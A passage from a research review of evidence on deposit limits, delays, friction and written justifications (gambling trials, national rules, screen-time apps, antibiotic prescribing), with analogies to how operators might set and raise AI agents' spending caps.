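| Empty box | £7.10 | 18.6% | £129 |

After 30 days, 284 of the 1,731 people (16%) no longer had a limit. The differences between the groups in removals and increases in the table are all small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, people who choose lower limits because of a screen may later undo some of the reduction, perhaps because some of the limits were lower than they wanted. Even then, the increases are much smaller than the initial gap between the groups' average limits.

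As at Paf, the people who loosened their limits were the heavier gamblers. Those who removed a limit deposited an average of £768 over the 30 days and lost £248, compared with £310 and £79 for those who kept theirs. They were also younger, with an average age of 35 compared with 40.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a second trial with bet365, which encouraged customers to reflect when setting a deposit limit. The trial divided 23,592 customers without a limit into three groups. The first saw the ordinary screen. The second could also write down the advice they would give someone else setting a limit, and the third could choose or write a reason for setting their own. Both extra steps were optional. Customers who wrote or chose something later received it in text messages, and saw it again whenever they reached their limit or tried to change it.

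The extra steps discouraged people from setting a limit. Of those shown the ordinary screen, 4.4% set one, compared with 3.6% of those invited to write advice and 2.9% of those asked for a reason. Average deposits were about the same in all three groups. Limits in the two reflection groups were lower on average, but this may only be because people who would have chosen very high limits gave up and set none.

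The reminder shown when customers tried to change a limit was the closest any of these trials came to testing friction on raising one. By day 30, none of the 861 people who set a limit had changed the amount, which is hard to reconcile with the increases in the earlier trial at the same company. Some had removed their limit, including about 9% of those who had used the ordinary screen. The team found no clear difference in removals between the groups, but calls this analysis "severely underpowered", meaning the trial had too few people to detect a realistic effect.

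Only 181 people in the reflection groups wrote or chose anything, so only they could be reminded of their own words. If 9% of them wanted to remove their limits, the reminder was tested on about 16 people. The test leaves open whether seeing an earlier reason makes someone less likely to raise a limit.

The Behavioural Insights Team had planned a stronger intervention, which would message a friend or colleague the customer had named if the customer passed a limit. bet365 said this was not technically feasible. It also ruled out including newly registered customers, about half of whom set a limit, so both trials relied on people who had mostly turned limits down before. Researchers who need a gambling company's customers can usually test only what the company is able and willing to build.

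### Friction on setting a limit and friction on raising it

Adding a step can make a limit more protective or less, depending on where the step comes. A step before setting a limit loses some of the people the limit might have protected, while a step before raising it affects people who already have a limit and want to get past it. Requiring a written reason could therefore do harm when people set a limit but good when they raise it, so the disappointing result of the reflection trial is not an argument against requiring one before a raise.

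There is good evidence that small obstacles reduce the number of limits people set. At Paf, the question in the registration form produced almost seven times as many limits as the tool in the menu. At bet365, even optional questions deterred between a fifth and a third of the people who would otherwise have set a limit.

In January 2026, the Behavioural Insights Team published results from a more recent trial, involving 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each lost more than £150 net on gambling within about a month. Two groups received a message in their banking app about the bank's block on gambling payments and its monthly spending limit, and a control group received no message. Customers had to message or phone the bank's staff to set up either tool, and lifting it took at least 72 hours.

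About 64% of recipients opened their message, but only 57 customers across all three groups set up a new block or limit. Over the following 11 weeks, gambling deposits were 1.2% and 3.0% lower in the two groups that received messages, differences well within what chance could produce. The team thinks that having to contact staff was an important barrier. This may be right, but the trial did not vary that requirement. Fewer than 3% of recipients clicked through for more information, so many were probably not interested enough for an easier process to have made a difference.

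Similar obstacles would probably stop some people from raising their limits too, but perhaps a smaller share. Someone who has just hit a limit and wants to bet has a stronger motive to persist than someone only mildly inclined to set one. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the friction needed to stop people grows with the square of their temptation. Requests that lapse unless the customer confirms them may be an exception, because a customer who has lost interest needs no resolve to let them lapse.

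Comparing the trials with each other doesn't show the effect of a delay either. At Paf, with a seven-day wait, a third of customers with limits loosened them. At bet365, with a 24-hour wait for increases, 16% had removed theirs. Other differences between the trials could explain this gap, since only Paf's customers were new, its trial lasted three times as long, and its figure includes increases as well as removals.

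Paf's refusal message offered a raise when the person was most likely to want one, as does the GitHub tool that asks for a higher number when a session reaches its spending cap. Paf at least made customers wait a week after following the link. The anchoring trial also suggests caution about the figures such a prompt displays. If the software proposes doubling the limit, or lists options up to $5,000, some operators may choose more than they would have typed into an empty box. This is a guess, because the trial tested gamblers' first limits and not operators' raises, but leaving the box empty has almost no downside.

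A trial of the delay itself would not have to be very large. A gambling company could randomly assign customers who ask for a higher limit to wait either a day or a week, require all of them to confirm at the end, and count how many let the request lapse. It would need about 390 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between lapse rates of 40% and 50%. If a third of customers with limits ask for a higher one within 90 days, as at Paf, about 2,300 customers with limits would be enough. When the Behavioural Insights Team was planning its anchoring trial, bet365 gave it data on 261,401 customers who had set deposit limits.

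Besides counting lapsed requests, the researchers would need to know what customers spent at other companies, perhaps from bank records, because a customer who has to wait at one company can open an account with another in a few minutes.

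## Gambling account records and national rules on raising limits

Even the largest trial with a gambling company ended with fewer than 2,000 people who had set a limit. Account records cover tens of thousands of customers and show how they use their limits when no researcher intervenes. But comparisons between these customers are not randomised, because customers mostly choose their own limits. National rules are also informative, because governments have had to decide how long a customer must wait for an increase and whether any amount is too high.

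### What Australian customers did with their limits

*Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use* (Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury, 2021) examined account data from July 2018 to June 2019 for 39,853 customers of six Australian betting companies. Of these customers, 6,313 (15.8%) used a deposit limit at some point. The share of customers who used a deposit limit as their only protective tool was 1.2% at one company and 36% at another.

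Many of these customers later changed their limits. Increases were the most common change, reductions were less common, and removals were the least common. Customers who made many changes were more likely than others to reduce or remove their limits. Heirene and colleagues suggest that the reductions may come from people trying to control their gambling, and the removals from people chasing their losses (betting more to win the money back). The same person could do both, by lowering a limit after losing money one weekend and removing it before the next weekend.

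The study recommends a longer delay before an increase takes effect, with customers able to cancel at any time during the wait. This is sensible, but the records do not show whether it works. They show that customers raised their limits but not why, so an increase that corrected a limit first set too low looks the same as one made during a losing streak.

Many customers' first limits were probably bad guesses. The median was $100 for customers who chose a daily limit, $100 for a weekly limit and $108 for a monthly one, yet a daily limit of $100 allows $3,000 over 30 days. Heavier bettors may have preferred daily limits, which would explain some of this difference. The same pattern would also appear if people typed a round number without working out what it added up to.

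When Australia's rule that customers must set a limit or opt out took effect in May 2019, five of the six companies already had some version of it. At the sixth, customers in the sample set about 36 times as many limits that month as in an average month before it. The rule seems to have had a much smaller effect on how many people keep a limit. Heirene and Wohl (2025), in *Setting limits on expectations*, report that only 8.5% of about 25,000 customers at two Australian sites had an active deposit limit in January 2024. They call this an apparent decline from an earlier figure of 16%, but that figure counts everybody who used a limit at any time in a year, not just those with a limit in force on one date.

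### Why few Norwegian customers changed theirs

Customers of Norsk Rikstoto, which has a monopoly on betting on horse races in Norway, seem to change their limits less often than Paf's customers. Norsk Rikstoto made loss limits compulsory in 2021. A loss limit caps what a customer can lose in a period, rather than what they can pay in. Anyone who did not choose a limit got a default of 5,000 kroner a month, or about €430. Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025), in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, found that only 9.1% of customers changed their limit that year, and most of those did so once. The main analysis followed the 104,413 people who bet in both 2021 and 2023, and most of them ended both years with the same limit. At Paf, a third of customers with limits loosened them within 90 days.

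People's tendency to leave a default unchanged can directly explain only a small part of the stability, because only 15.1% of the customers had set no limit of their own. Another 67.1% had chosen a limit of 5,000 kroner or less. The default may have influenced some of those choices, as the figures on bet365's menu did, but the study had no group without a default for comparison.

A better explanation is that the limits rarely stopped anybody, so customers had little reason to raise them. Among customers on the default, the median loss in 2023 was 1,179 kroner, and about three-quarters lost less in the year than the default allowed them to lose in one month. These are net figures from two years later, and winnings in one month can offset heavy losses in another. Still, the losses are so far below the default that most of these customers probably never reached their limit.

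Tørdal and colleagues had no data on whether customers reached their limits, so they could not calculate the most useful figure, the share of people who raised a limit after it stopped them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers with a limit reach it, and 90 of those raise it. Only 9% of all the customers have raised their limit, but 90% of those who reached it have. Similarly, a company that reports few raises to its AI agents' spending caps could still be raising most of the caps that its agents reach.

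Most of the changes customers made to their limits in 2021 were probably increases, since the median new limit was 10,000 kroner, twice the default, and at least a quarter of new limits were 20,000 kroner or more. Increases took effect after two days, while reductions applied immediately.

Customers with higher limits in 2021 also gambled more heavily in 2023. The company's risk-scoring software classed 46.0% of those with limits between 12,001 and 20,000 kroner as being at moderate to high risk of gambling problems, compared with 2.0% of those with limits up to 5,000. Tørdal and colleagues suggest that a compulsory maximum of 5,000 kroner might therefore protect people in the long term. The comparison only weakly supports this, because people who intend to gamble heavily choose high limits. The software also uses changes in limits as an input, so its risk scores are not independent of the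 limits.

### Limits that stop play and limits that only warn

One company lets casino players in Ontario choose what happens when they reach their limit. A "hard lock" stops them from continuing, while a "soft lock" lets them carry on. Researchers compared players' records for the 180 days before and after they signed up. Players who chose the hard lock bet less, lost less per visit and played for less time per visit. Those who chose the soft lock reduced their betting by less, and they visited more often. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that limits work better when people cannot pass them.

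The difference may be due as much to which players chose each lock as to the locks themselves. Players who chose the hard lock had probably decided more firmly to cut down, and might have done so with a soft lock too. Some may also have signed up after an unusually heavy spell of gambling, and would probably have gambled less afterwards anyway.

The comparison also leaves out most of the people who chose the hard lock. Of roughly 630 people, 381 had no recorded play on any day except the day they signed up, and another 86 had only one other visit. Only about 160, a quarter, had enough visits to compare. The result applies to fairly regular players, and nobody can tell from these records how the lock affected the rest.

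Even so, a hard lock probably has some effect on people who reach their limit, because it ends visits that would otherwise have continued. To cancel that effect, players would have to gamble correspondingly more on other visits or at another company.

### Getting past a limit by waiting or by asking

A customer can also defeat a delay by waiting it out. *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* (Hing, Smith and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 29 Australians who gambled online, ten of whom had recently sought treatment. One of these ten, a 49-year-old man who bet on races, said he had repeatedly set a limit with good intentions, waited the three weeks until he could change it, and then changed it.

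This man knew about the wait in advance and had to get through it only once. A delay before a permanent increase protects a person only until the increase takes effect, and the higher limit then applies whenever he has the urge to bet. If the increase had expired after a week, he would have had to wait again each time he wanted to raise the limit. Another man in treatment found that a limit did stop his impulse bets, because he could do no more damage once he could not deposit more money. Interviews with so few people show that both things happen but not how often.

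Other customers get past a limit by asking. In Sweden, a gambling company must contact any customer who raises a limit or sets a deposit limit above 10,000 kronor (about €880) a month. *What do they say they are doing?* (Lakew and Lindner, 2025) examines the customer protection plans that 52 companies sent to the Swedish regulator in 2020. Companies typically planned to enforce a limit if they could not reach the customer, but customers who answered and said they could manage the increase or afford the spending could often exceed it. Under one plan, as the researchers paraphrase it, customers could raise their limit if they said they were in control of their gambling and had the money.

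These plans record what companies intended in 2020, so actual practice may have been stricter or laxer. But the procedure itself is weak, because asking the requester whether a raise is a good idea will seldom lead to a refusal. Lakew and Lindner point out that people with gambling problems may be especially unlikely to refuse consent. The approver here also earns more if the raise is approved.

### Lower at once, raise later

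In 2014, the European Commission recommended that gambling customers be able to lower a limit immediately, but that an increase take effect at least 24 hours after the request. The recommendation does not bind member states, though many have adopted the pattern. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed the laws of 30 European countries as of autumn 2024 and found that 27 had some provision for limits on online gambling. Where the law dealt with changes, reductions applied at once or as soon as possible, and increases took between 24 hours and seven days. Auer and Griffiths, in *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players*, list a 24-hour wait in Ontario and seven days in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain.

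The rules treat raising a limit differently from lowering one because a customer who raises it on impulse can lose the rent money, which is worse than missing an evening's entertainment after lowering it on impulse. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent's limits, although lowering those hastily can interrupt useful work.

It is less clear why the wait should be a day in one country and a week in another. A one-day wait outlasts most gambling sessions but does little to keep anyone to a monthly budget.

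Online gambling companies in Britain must make customers wait 24 hours and confirm again before raising a limit, as bet365 does, under the rules in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*. They must apply reductions immediately unless a technical failure prevents it.

Britain has also been changing how gambling companies present limits. Since 31 October 2025, companies have had to give customers an empty box in which to enter the amount, the design that led to lower limits in the Behavioural Insights Team's trial. They must also prompt customers to review their account information every six months, and those without a limit to reconsider setting one at least once a year.

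In a second phase, companies may use the name "deposit limit" only for a gross limit, which counts every deposit and ignores withdrawals. A net limit, which subtracts withdrawals, can be much less strict at the same amount. For example, a customer with a weekly limit of £100 who deposits £100 and withdraws £60 can deposit another £60 that week under a net limit, but nothing more under a gross limit.

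The second phase was due on 30 June 2026. The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) moved it to 30 September to give companies more time for technical work. That notice dates from May, so it does not show whether the rules started on time.

### Maximums that customers cannot simply raise

A delay still leaves the final decision to the customer. Some countries also set a maximum that customers cannot exceed just by waiting:

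| Country | Maximum | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Losses of 20,000 kroner (about €1,700) a month | Separately at each of the two monopoly companies |
| Finland | Losses of €500 a day and €2,000 a month | Fast-paced online games at the state monopoly |
| Germany | Deposits of €1,000 a month | All licensed online companies combined, apart from some lotteries |

When Marionneau and colleagues wrote their review, Finland was planning to replace its gambling monopoly, and they expected the country's limits to apply separately at each company afterwards.

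Germany has the most elaborate procedure for exceptions. Customers set their own monthly limit when they register, and the form must not display the €1,000 maximum unless they try to enter more. A central register checks deposits across companies. The regulator can allow companies to grant higher limits, up to €10,000. The customer must then accept a loss limit of at most 20% of the new deposit limit and prove their financial standing every year, and the company must watch for signs of harmful gambling.

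Stricter conditions apply to limits above €10,000. The customer must be at least 21, and the company must monitor them more closely and immediately report signs of risky gambling to the regulator. No more than 1% of the company's active customers may have such a limit, and nobody may have one above €30,000.

This comes close to the arrangement that Amador and colleagues thought would avoid the trade-off between commitment and flexibility, in which an outsider verifies the need. In practice, though, the verification may be weak. According to Auer and Griffiths, the approved affordability check looks only for credit defaults and does not examine a customer's income or source of wealth. It can identify some people who are already in financial trouble, but it can't show that a customer can afford to deposit €10,000 a month.

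The way a company calculates limits can also weaken a maximum that nobody has formally raised. At Norsk Rikstoto, customers can carry unused parts of their loss limit forward for up to three months and can choose to add past winnings to the amount they may lose. This is why Tørdal and colleagues found 262 customers with recorded limits above the 20,000-kroner maximum. The largest new limit recorded in 2021 was 1.5 million kroner.

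### Whether delays and maximums reduce gambling

Nobody appears to have compared customers' behaviour before and after a country introduced or lengthened a delay on limit increases. Few studies have evaluated maximums either. Marionneau and colleagues found little research on the effects of any of these policies and called for an evaluation of the German system in particular.

The one before-and-after figure cited comes from the Swedish state-owned company Svenska Spel. In 2022, it capped deposits by customers aged 18 and 19 at 1,000 kronor (about €88) a month. The company estimates that the share of this group with potentially harmful gambling fell from 9% to 3%. This is encouraging, but the company was assessing its own policy. If its measure of harmful gambling includes the amount people spend, a cap on deposits will lower it almost automatically. The figure also can't show what these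 customers did at other companies.

Finland provides somewhat broader evidence. Auer and Griffiths cite an analysis of the Finnish gambling monopoly's data from 2019 to 2022, which found that compulsory limits and reduced availability lowered gambling at physical venues without an offsetting rise in the monopoly's online gambling or other products. It is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the limits, because Finland introduced them alongside other restrictions and the period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

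Auer and Griffiths themselves compared 926,086 people who gambled at selected websites in October 2025. They conclude that stricter regulation goes with lower spending:

| Country | Maximum on deposits | Median total bet in the month | Median deposited | A quarter deposited more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €1,000 a month across companies | €74 | €100 | €350 |
| Netherlands | €700 a month per company without an affordability check (€300 for young adults) | €317 | €90 | €275 |
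| Britain | None | €215 | €108 | €409 |
| Spain | None, but a default limit | €150 | €160 | €610 |
| Canada (Ontario) | None | €272 | €129 | €615 |
| United States | None | €395 | €188 | €717 |

German customers bet the least, but the deposit maximum is probably not the main reason, because the median German customer deposited slightly more than the median Dutch customer and almost as much as the median British one. Germany also limits stakes on online slot machines to €1 and requires a pause between spins. Both rules reduce how much people can bet, regardless of any deposit limit.

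The figures for heavier gamblers fit the idea that maximums work somewhat better. The top quarter of customers deposited less in Germany and the Netherlands than in the four places without a maximum. But this compares countries at one moment, and they differ in much more than their rules. The websites were not a random sample, and the data leave out what these customers spent elsewhere.

### Moving to another site

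The main problem with almost all of this evidence is that it leaves out money spent elsewhere. If a customer reaches a limit at one company and continues gambling at another, the limit appears to have worked in the first company's records.

Hing, Smith and colleagues interviewed people in treatment, several of whom had barred themselves from one gambling company and then opened an account with another. One man said that when he took a three-month break from a company, he would be gambling elsewhere within days or weeks. Another used his wife's details to reopen accounts at companies he had barred himself from.

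Surveys in Norway suggest that most people do not switch companies after reaching a limit. Heirene and Wohl report that between 16% and 18% of higher-risk players said they did, and lower-risk players were somewhat less likely to do so. If these answers are accurate, a limit at one company still restricts most of the people who need it. But people may not admit to using an unlicensed site, and a survey of a company's current customers will miss those who have left. Norway's main companies are also monopolies, so Norwegians who want to switch may have to find a foreign site, while people in Britain or Spain can easily move to another licensed company.

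Estimates of how much people gamble on unlicensed foreign sites are also contested. Auer and Griffiths cite a review of the Nordic countries, which concluded that the industry's estimates are probably higher than governments' estimates. Gambling companies that oppose strict limits can use high estimates to argue that limits drive customers to these sites.

Where customers can easily switch between licensed companies, a limit at each one may do little to restrict total spending. In Spain, every new account has had a default limit of €3,000 a month, so someone with accounts at five companies could deposit €15,000 a month without requesting an increase. An operator who gives an AI agent a separate budget with each of several providers has the same problem.

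Spain is following Germany in counting deposits across companies. In October 2026, its consumer affairs ministry launched a system, run by the gambling regulator, that will add up each player's deposits at all licensed companies (Tupikova, 2026, *Spain Launches Cross-Operator Deposit Limit and Player Portal*). The nationwide limit takes effect in March 2027 (Dawson, 2026, *Spain to introduce new online gambling deposit limits next March*). If the regulator keeps each player's combined deposits from the months before March, researchers could compare the same people's spending before and after the limit, including any move from one licensed company to another. They would still need bank records to see who moved to an unlicensed company.

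## Experiments on delays, friction and written reasons outside gambling

In a 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait before they could exceed a daily time limit they had set for themselves on a smartphone app. The gambling trials did not vary the wait in this way. Other relevant trials took place in clinics and hospitals, where a computer asked doctors for a written reason, warned staff after they broke a rule, or refused an order almost outright.

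### Daily limits on phone apps

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. Of the 1,933 people in the analysis, 1,150 could also use the app to set daily time limits on their other apps, and the remaining 783 could not.

People could loosen a limit, but the change took effect the next day. To get more time the same day, they could "snooze" the limit by entering a number of extra minutes, which became available after a delay. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or no snooze option.

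Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used six tempting apps, including Facebook and YouTube, for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16%. The effect faded only slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Setting limits was optional, but 89% of people set at least one that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final three weeks. About 4% permanently opted out of the limits. When offered a choice between money and three more weeks with the feature, people were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep it.

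Uptake was much higher than in the gambling trials, but the study's setup helped. The surveys asked people how much time they would ideally spend on each app, then encouraged them to set that as their limit. Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. Participants also received $25 for completing the surveys and keeping the app installed, which gave them a reason not to delete it if it irritated them.

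The limits reduced use by less than people had planned. If nobody had got past them, they would have cut use across all apps by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. Use of the six main apps actually fell by 22 minutes a day, and Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to snoozing. A company that looked only at its list of spending caps would similarly overestimate their effect, because the list would not show how often people had granted extra money for the day.

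People with limits also spent some of the time they saved on other screen use. They spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, and reported spending about 4 more minutes a day on the same six apps on other devices. The second figure is imprecise, but together the two figures suggest that total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day.

The two ways of loosening a limit seem worth copying for agents. A snooze added minutes for one day and left the limit in place for the next. Similarly, an operator who needs files converted tonight could grant an agent another $20 for tonight, but would have to wait until morning to change the standing limit of $50. The next raise would still start from $50.

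### The missing comparison between delays

The experiment could have shown how much a 20-minute delay achieves compared with a 2-minute delay or none. Allcott and colleagues wrote in their analysis plan that varying the delay would help show how long temptation lasts and how people trade off commitment against flexibility. They intended to report snoozing and screen time separately for each delay.

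Allcott and colleagues have apparently never published these results. Their main paper combines all five groups and leaves the comparison to a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared. Their June 2026 policy brief on the experiment still treats the limits as a single intervention.

The combined average reduction of 22 minutes is compatible with very different effects of delay. About a fifth of the people with limits could not snooze. If they achieved the full 53-minute reduction, they would account for almost 11 of the 22 minutes, and the other four groups would have averaged about 14 minutes each. But people who knew they could not snooze may have set looser limits, so all five groups could have averaged close to 22 minutes.

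The online appendix by Allcott and colleagues reports that between 95% and 97% of each group still had usage data in the final period, with no detectable difference between groups. So the strictest version did not drive large numbers of people out of the study, although payment gave them a reason to stay and they could opt out of the limits without leaving.

Even a full set of results would have been uncertain evidence about operators, because deadlines pressure them more often than passing urges do. The delay would at least be cheap. If waiting costs a team $50 an hour in idle work, a 20-minute delay costs about $17. A company with many agents could learn more by randomly varying the delay on its own requests to raise their limits.

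### Waits of a few seconds

Much shorter waits can change behaviour too, at least when the behaviour is a habit. When people try to open an app they have chosen to avoid, the phone app "one sec" shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds, and then lets them continue or close the app. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks.

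On average, the users closed the app again in 36% of their attempts. By the sixth week they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. With 63% as many attempts, and only about two-thirds of those completed, actual openings fell by 57%. The study compares people with their own first week rather than with people who did not have "one sec". Some users probably installed it when they were unusually annoyed with their phone use, and might have cut back anyway.

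Grüning and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 500 people to find out which part of the interruption mattered. Participants decided whether to watch social media videos, and the researchers tested the message, the wait and the option to cancel separately. The option to cancel reduced viewing the most. The wait also reduced it, but the message made no difference.

This suggests a small change to the prompt that appears when an agent reaches its limit. If the prompt only asks for a higher number, raising the limit is the obvious next step. The prompt could offer "stop here and show the log" just as prominently. Adding a sentence that asks the operator to think carefully about costs would probably achieve little. The comparison is loose, because a person loses almost nothing by skipping a video, while an operator who stops an agent may lose half a day's work. But the option to stop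 would not prevent anyone from continuing, so adding it would do little harm.

Over longer periods people seem to get used to the wait. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.3 million interruptions from 1,039 people who had used "one sec" for an average of 13.4 weeks. The default wait was six seconds. People continued to the app 67% of the time, and the share of attempts they abandoned fell over the weeks.

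A falling share of abandoned attempts could mean that the friction was working or that it was failing. The number of attempts also fell, steeply at first and then more slowly. If people were opening apps less often out of habit, most of the remaining attempts would have had a purpose, so people would have had reason to complete them. One user described this change. Another had got used to waiting, and said "it's just something that I have to do to get into Instagram". The records do not include people's reasons, so they cannot show which experience was more common.

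The same ambiguity would arise with a six-second wait before each raise to an agent's limit. If operators withdrew a third of their requests in January but only a tenth in June, they might have learned to ask only when they had a good reason, or just to ignore the wait. Someone would have to check whether the June requests were better justified to find out.

The average user in this study faced about 13 interruptions a day. More than a quarter of users had at least one gap of more than two days in their records, which Haliburton and colleagues interpret as a break from the app. These breaks were most likely to start on a Friday. Attempts to open the target apps rose sharply just before the breaks, so people may have switched the friction off when they were encountering it most often. When they returned, their attempts started high but soon fell again.

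The study had no control group, and one of its co-authors owns the company that makes "one sec". Haliburton and colleagues also recruited people through a banner inside the app, which excluded anyone who had already stopped using it. The figures therefore probably overstate how long the friction's effect lasts across everyone who tries the app.

### Restrictions that people can loosen at once

People who can loosen a restriction at the moment it bothers them often loosen it little by little. HabitLab, a tool for spending less time on distracting websites, lets its users choose how demanding its obstacles should be. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs et al., 2021) examined the records of more than 8,000 users. Most started with demanding obstacles and moved to easier ones over time, even though the harder obstacles did more to shorten visits. More than half ended up with no obstacles.

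When HabitLab offered to save these users' choice of an easier setting, they often declined and asked it to check again on the next visit, apparently expecting to choose a harder one then. An operator who turns on auto-approval "just for this afternoon" may be making the same mistake. The remedy is to have the strict setting return automatically, so that keeping the loose one requires a decision.

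In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, by contrast, most people kept their limits for 12 weeks. The next-day rule may explain part of the difference, because raising the standing limit didn't give people more time on Facebook until the next day. But those participants were in a paid study with regular surveys, while nobody was checking on HabitLab's users. The two studies also used different tools with different people, so comparing them can't show how much the next-day rule contributed.

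Soft limits can still have some effect. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a three-week randomised trial with 70 iPhone users. An app called Wellspent showed a full-screen reminder when people reached a time limit they had set, and let them either quit or continue. People with the reminders spent significantly less time on the social media apps that troubled them most, but did not become more confident in their ability to control their use. The trial was too short to show whether they would eventually start dismissing the reminders automatically.

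Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, according to the review of earlier work in *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on how strict self-imposed limits should be. The paper gives Apple's Screen Time, which has a button for ignoring the limit, as an example of a tool that may be too easy to override. But people can respond to a strict tool by abandoning it. Haliburton and colleagues cite a study of the app GoalKeeper that found light restrictions gave the best balance between effectiveness and user experience.

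Friction can outperform a lockout. Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a system that slightly interferes with taps and other gestures while people use an app they want to avoid. In a field experiment with 42 people, it reduced use by 15.6% more than a timed lockout did, and people found it more acceptable. The experiment was small, and the result depends on which lockout the researchers chose. But it suggests slowing an agent down as an option between stopping it and letting it run freely. If an agent could spend only $5 an hour after reaching its limit, it would continue a useful job, and a faulty agent would do much less damage before somebody looked.

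A generous limit can also increase use. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set a time limit for browsing Pinterest, an image-sharing site, spent longer on it than people without one. They apparently saw the time up to the limit as set aside for browsing. Very low limits, such as 15 seconds in a five-minute task, did reduce browsing.

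These results are compatible with those of Allcott and colleagues, whose participants mostly chose limits below their usual use. But they do suggest a risk in setting ceilings far above what a task needs. A team with a monthly agent budget of $5,000 may start looking for ways to use the last $2,000, even though the person who set the budget meant it as an emergency stop. Giving the team a lower figure for expected spending, separate from the emergency ceiling, could reduce this risk.

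### How strict a commitment people choose

People sometimes prefer a stricter commitment to a weaker one. In *Self-Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2015) gave American participants money to divide between two savings accounts that paid the same interest. One account allowed withdrawals at any time. The other restricted withdrawals until a date the participant had chosen, and the researchers randomly varied the strictness of the restriction.

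| Restriction on early withdrawal | Average share of the money put in the restricted account |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 10% | 39% |
| Penalty of 20% | 45% |
| No early withdrawal | 56% |

Participants put money in the restricted account even though it paid no more than the other, and they put in the most when they could not withdraw it early. Someone who cared only about returns and access to their money would have put nothing in it. Beshears and colleagues show that this behavior is to be expected of people who know they will be tempted to spend and want protection against it.

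The experiment measured what people wanted from a commitment, and it can't show whether the strictest account would be best for them over many years. The money was also a windfall, so few participants would have needed it for rent. By contrast, an operator who imposes a hard limit on an agent gives up access to something the business may depend on.

But people may want a firm commitment and still misjudge how firm it needs to be, as John's savers probably did when they chose their own penalties.

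This is a reason not to let the person who will later want to raise an agent's limit decide how hard raising it should be. A developer who works alone has to make that decision themselves, but can base it on their own record. If they raised the limit within a minute each of the last eight times they hit it, a confirmation box is clearly too weak, and they could try making raises take effect the next day.

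### Reasons that other people will read

Asking people to state a purpose may work better than showing them a message. Haliburton and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyngs and colleagues in which people had to say why they were opening Facebook and later saw reminders of their answer. These participants visited Facebook less often and spent less time on it. In the "one sec" experiment, participants only had to read the message, which may be why the message had no effect.

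In these experiments, only the person who gave the reason saw it. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when others can read it too. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics do not help. The researchers tested three interventions for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one or several of the interventions.

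In the first intervention, the computer suggested other treatments when a clinician was about to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these infections. The second prompted the clinician to write a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record read "no justification given". Neither entry appeared if the clinician cancelled the prescription. The third was a regular email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those with the fewest inappropriate prescriptions.

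| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The written justification had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between the three interventions are small. A before-and-after study would have attributed a fall of 18 points to it. Judging by the control group, 11 of those points would probably have come anyway, perhaps because all the clinicians had received training on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. A company that introduced written reasons for raising limits alongside training and a stern memo could easily give the written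 reasons too much credit in the same way.

This trial is probably the closest experimental evidence for requiring a written reason before an operator raises an agent's limit. In both cases a busy professional wants to go ahead, has the authority to, and can usually think of something to write. The trial can't separate the effect of having to write a justification from the effect of knowing a colleague might read it, because the requirement involved both. Typing a sentence probably wasn't much of an obstacle, so the prospect of a colleague reading it may well explain most of the effect.

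Raising an agent's limit differs from prescribing antibiotics in two important ways. Medical guidelines defined in advance which prescriptions were inappropriate, but few companies have a comparable standard for raises. And a doctor can usually refuse an antibiotic for a cold without harming the patient, while refusing a raise may leave useful work unfinished. A form for raises should therefore ask for specific facts, such as how much of the task is complete and what the last $20 bought.

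The benefit of the written justification also depended on keeping the requirement in place. Linder and colleagues (2017) returned to the same practices 12 months after the 18-month interventions had ended. Inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had previously had to justify prescriptions, and from 4.8% to 6.3% among those who had received the comparison emails. In the control group it had continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%.

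### Logs that somebody answers

A log may protect a limit by discouraging bad decisions or by helping people investigate afterwards. It can discourage bad decisions only if people expect somebody to read it. Hospitals offer a good test because their computers record who opens each patient's file, and staff sometimes open the files of relatives, neighbours or celebrities without a medical reason.

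In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022), Jiang and colleagues studied 444 employees whom a large American academic medical centre's monitoring system had caught opening patient files without authorization. The hospital promptly emailed a warning to 219 of them and sent nothing to the other 225. Of those warned, 4 (2%) improperly opened a file again, compared with 90 (40%) of the others.

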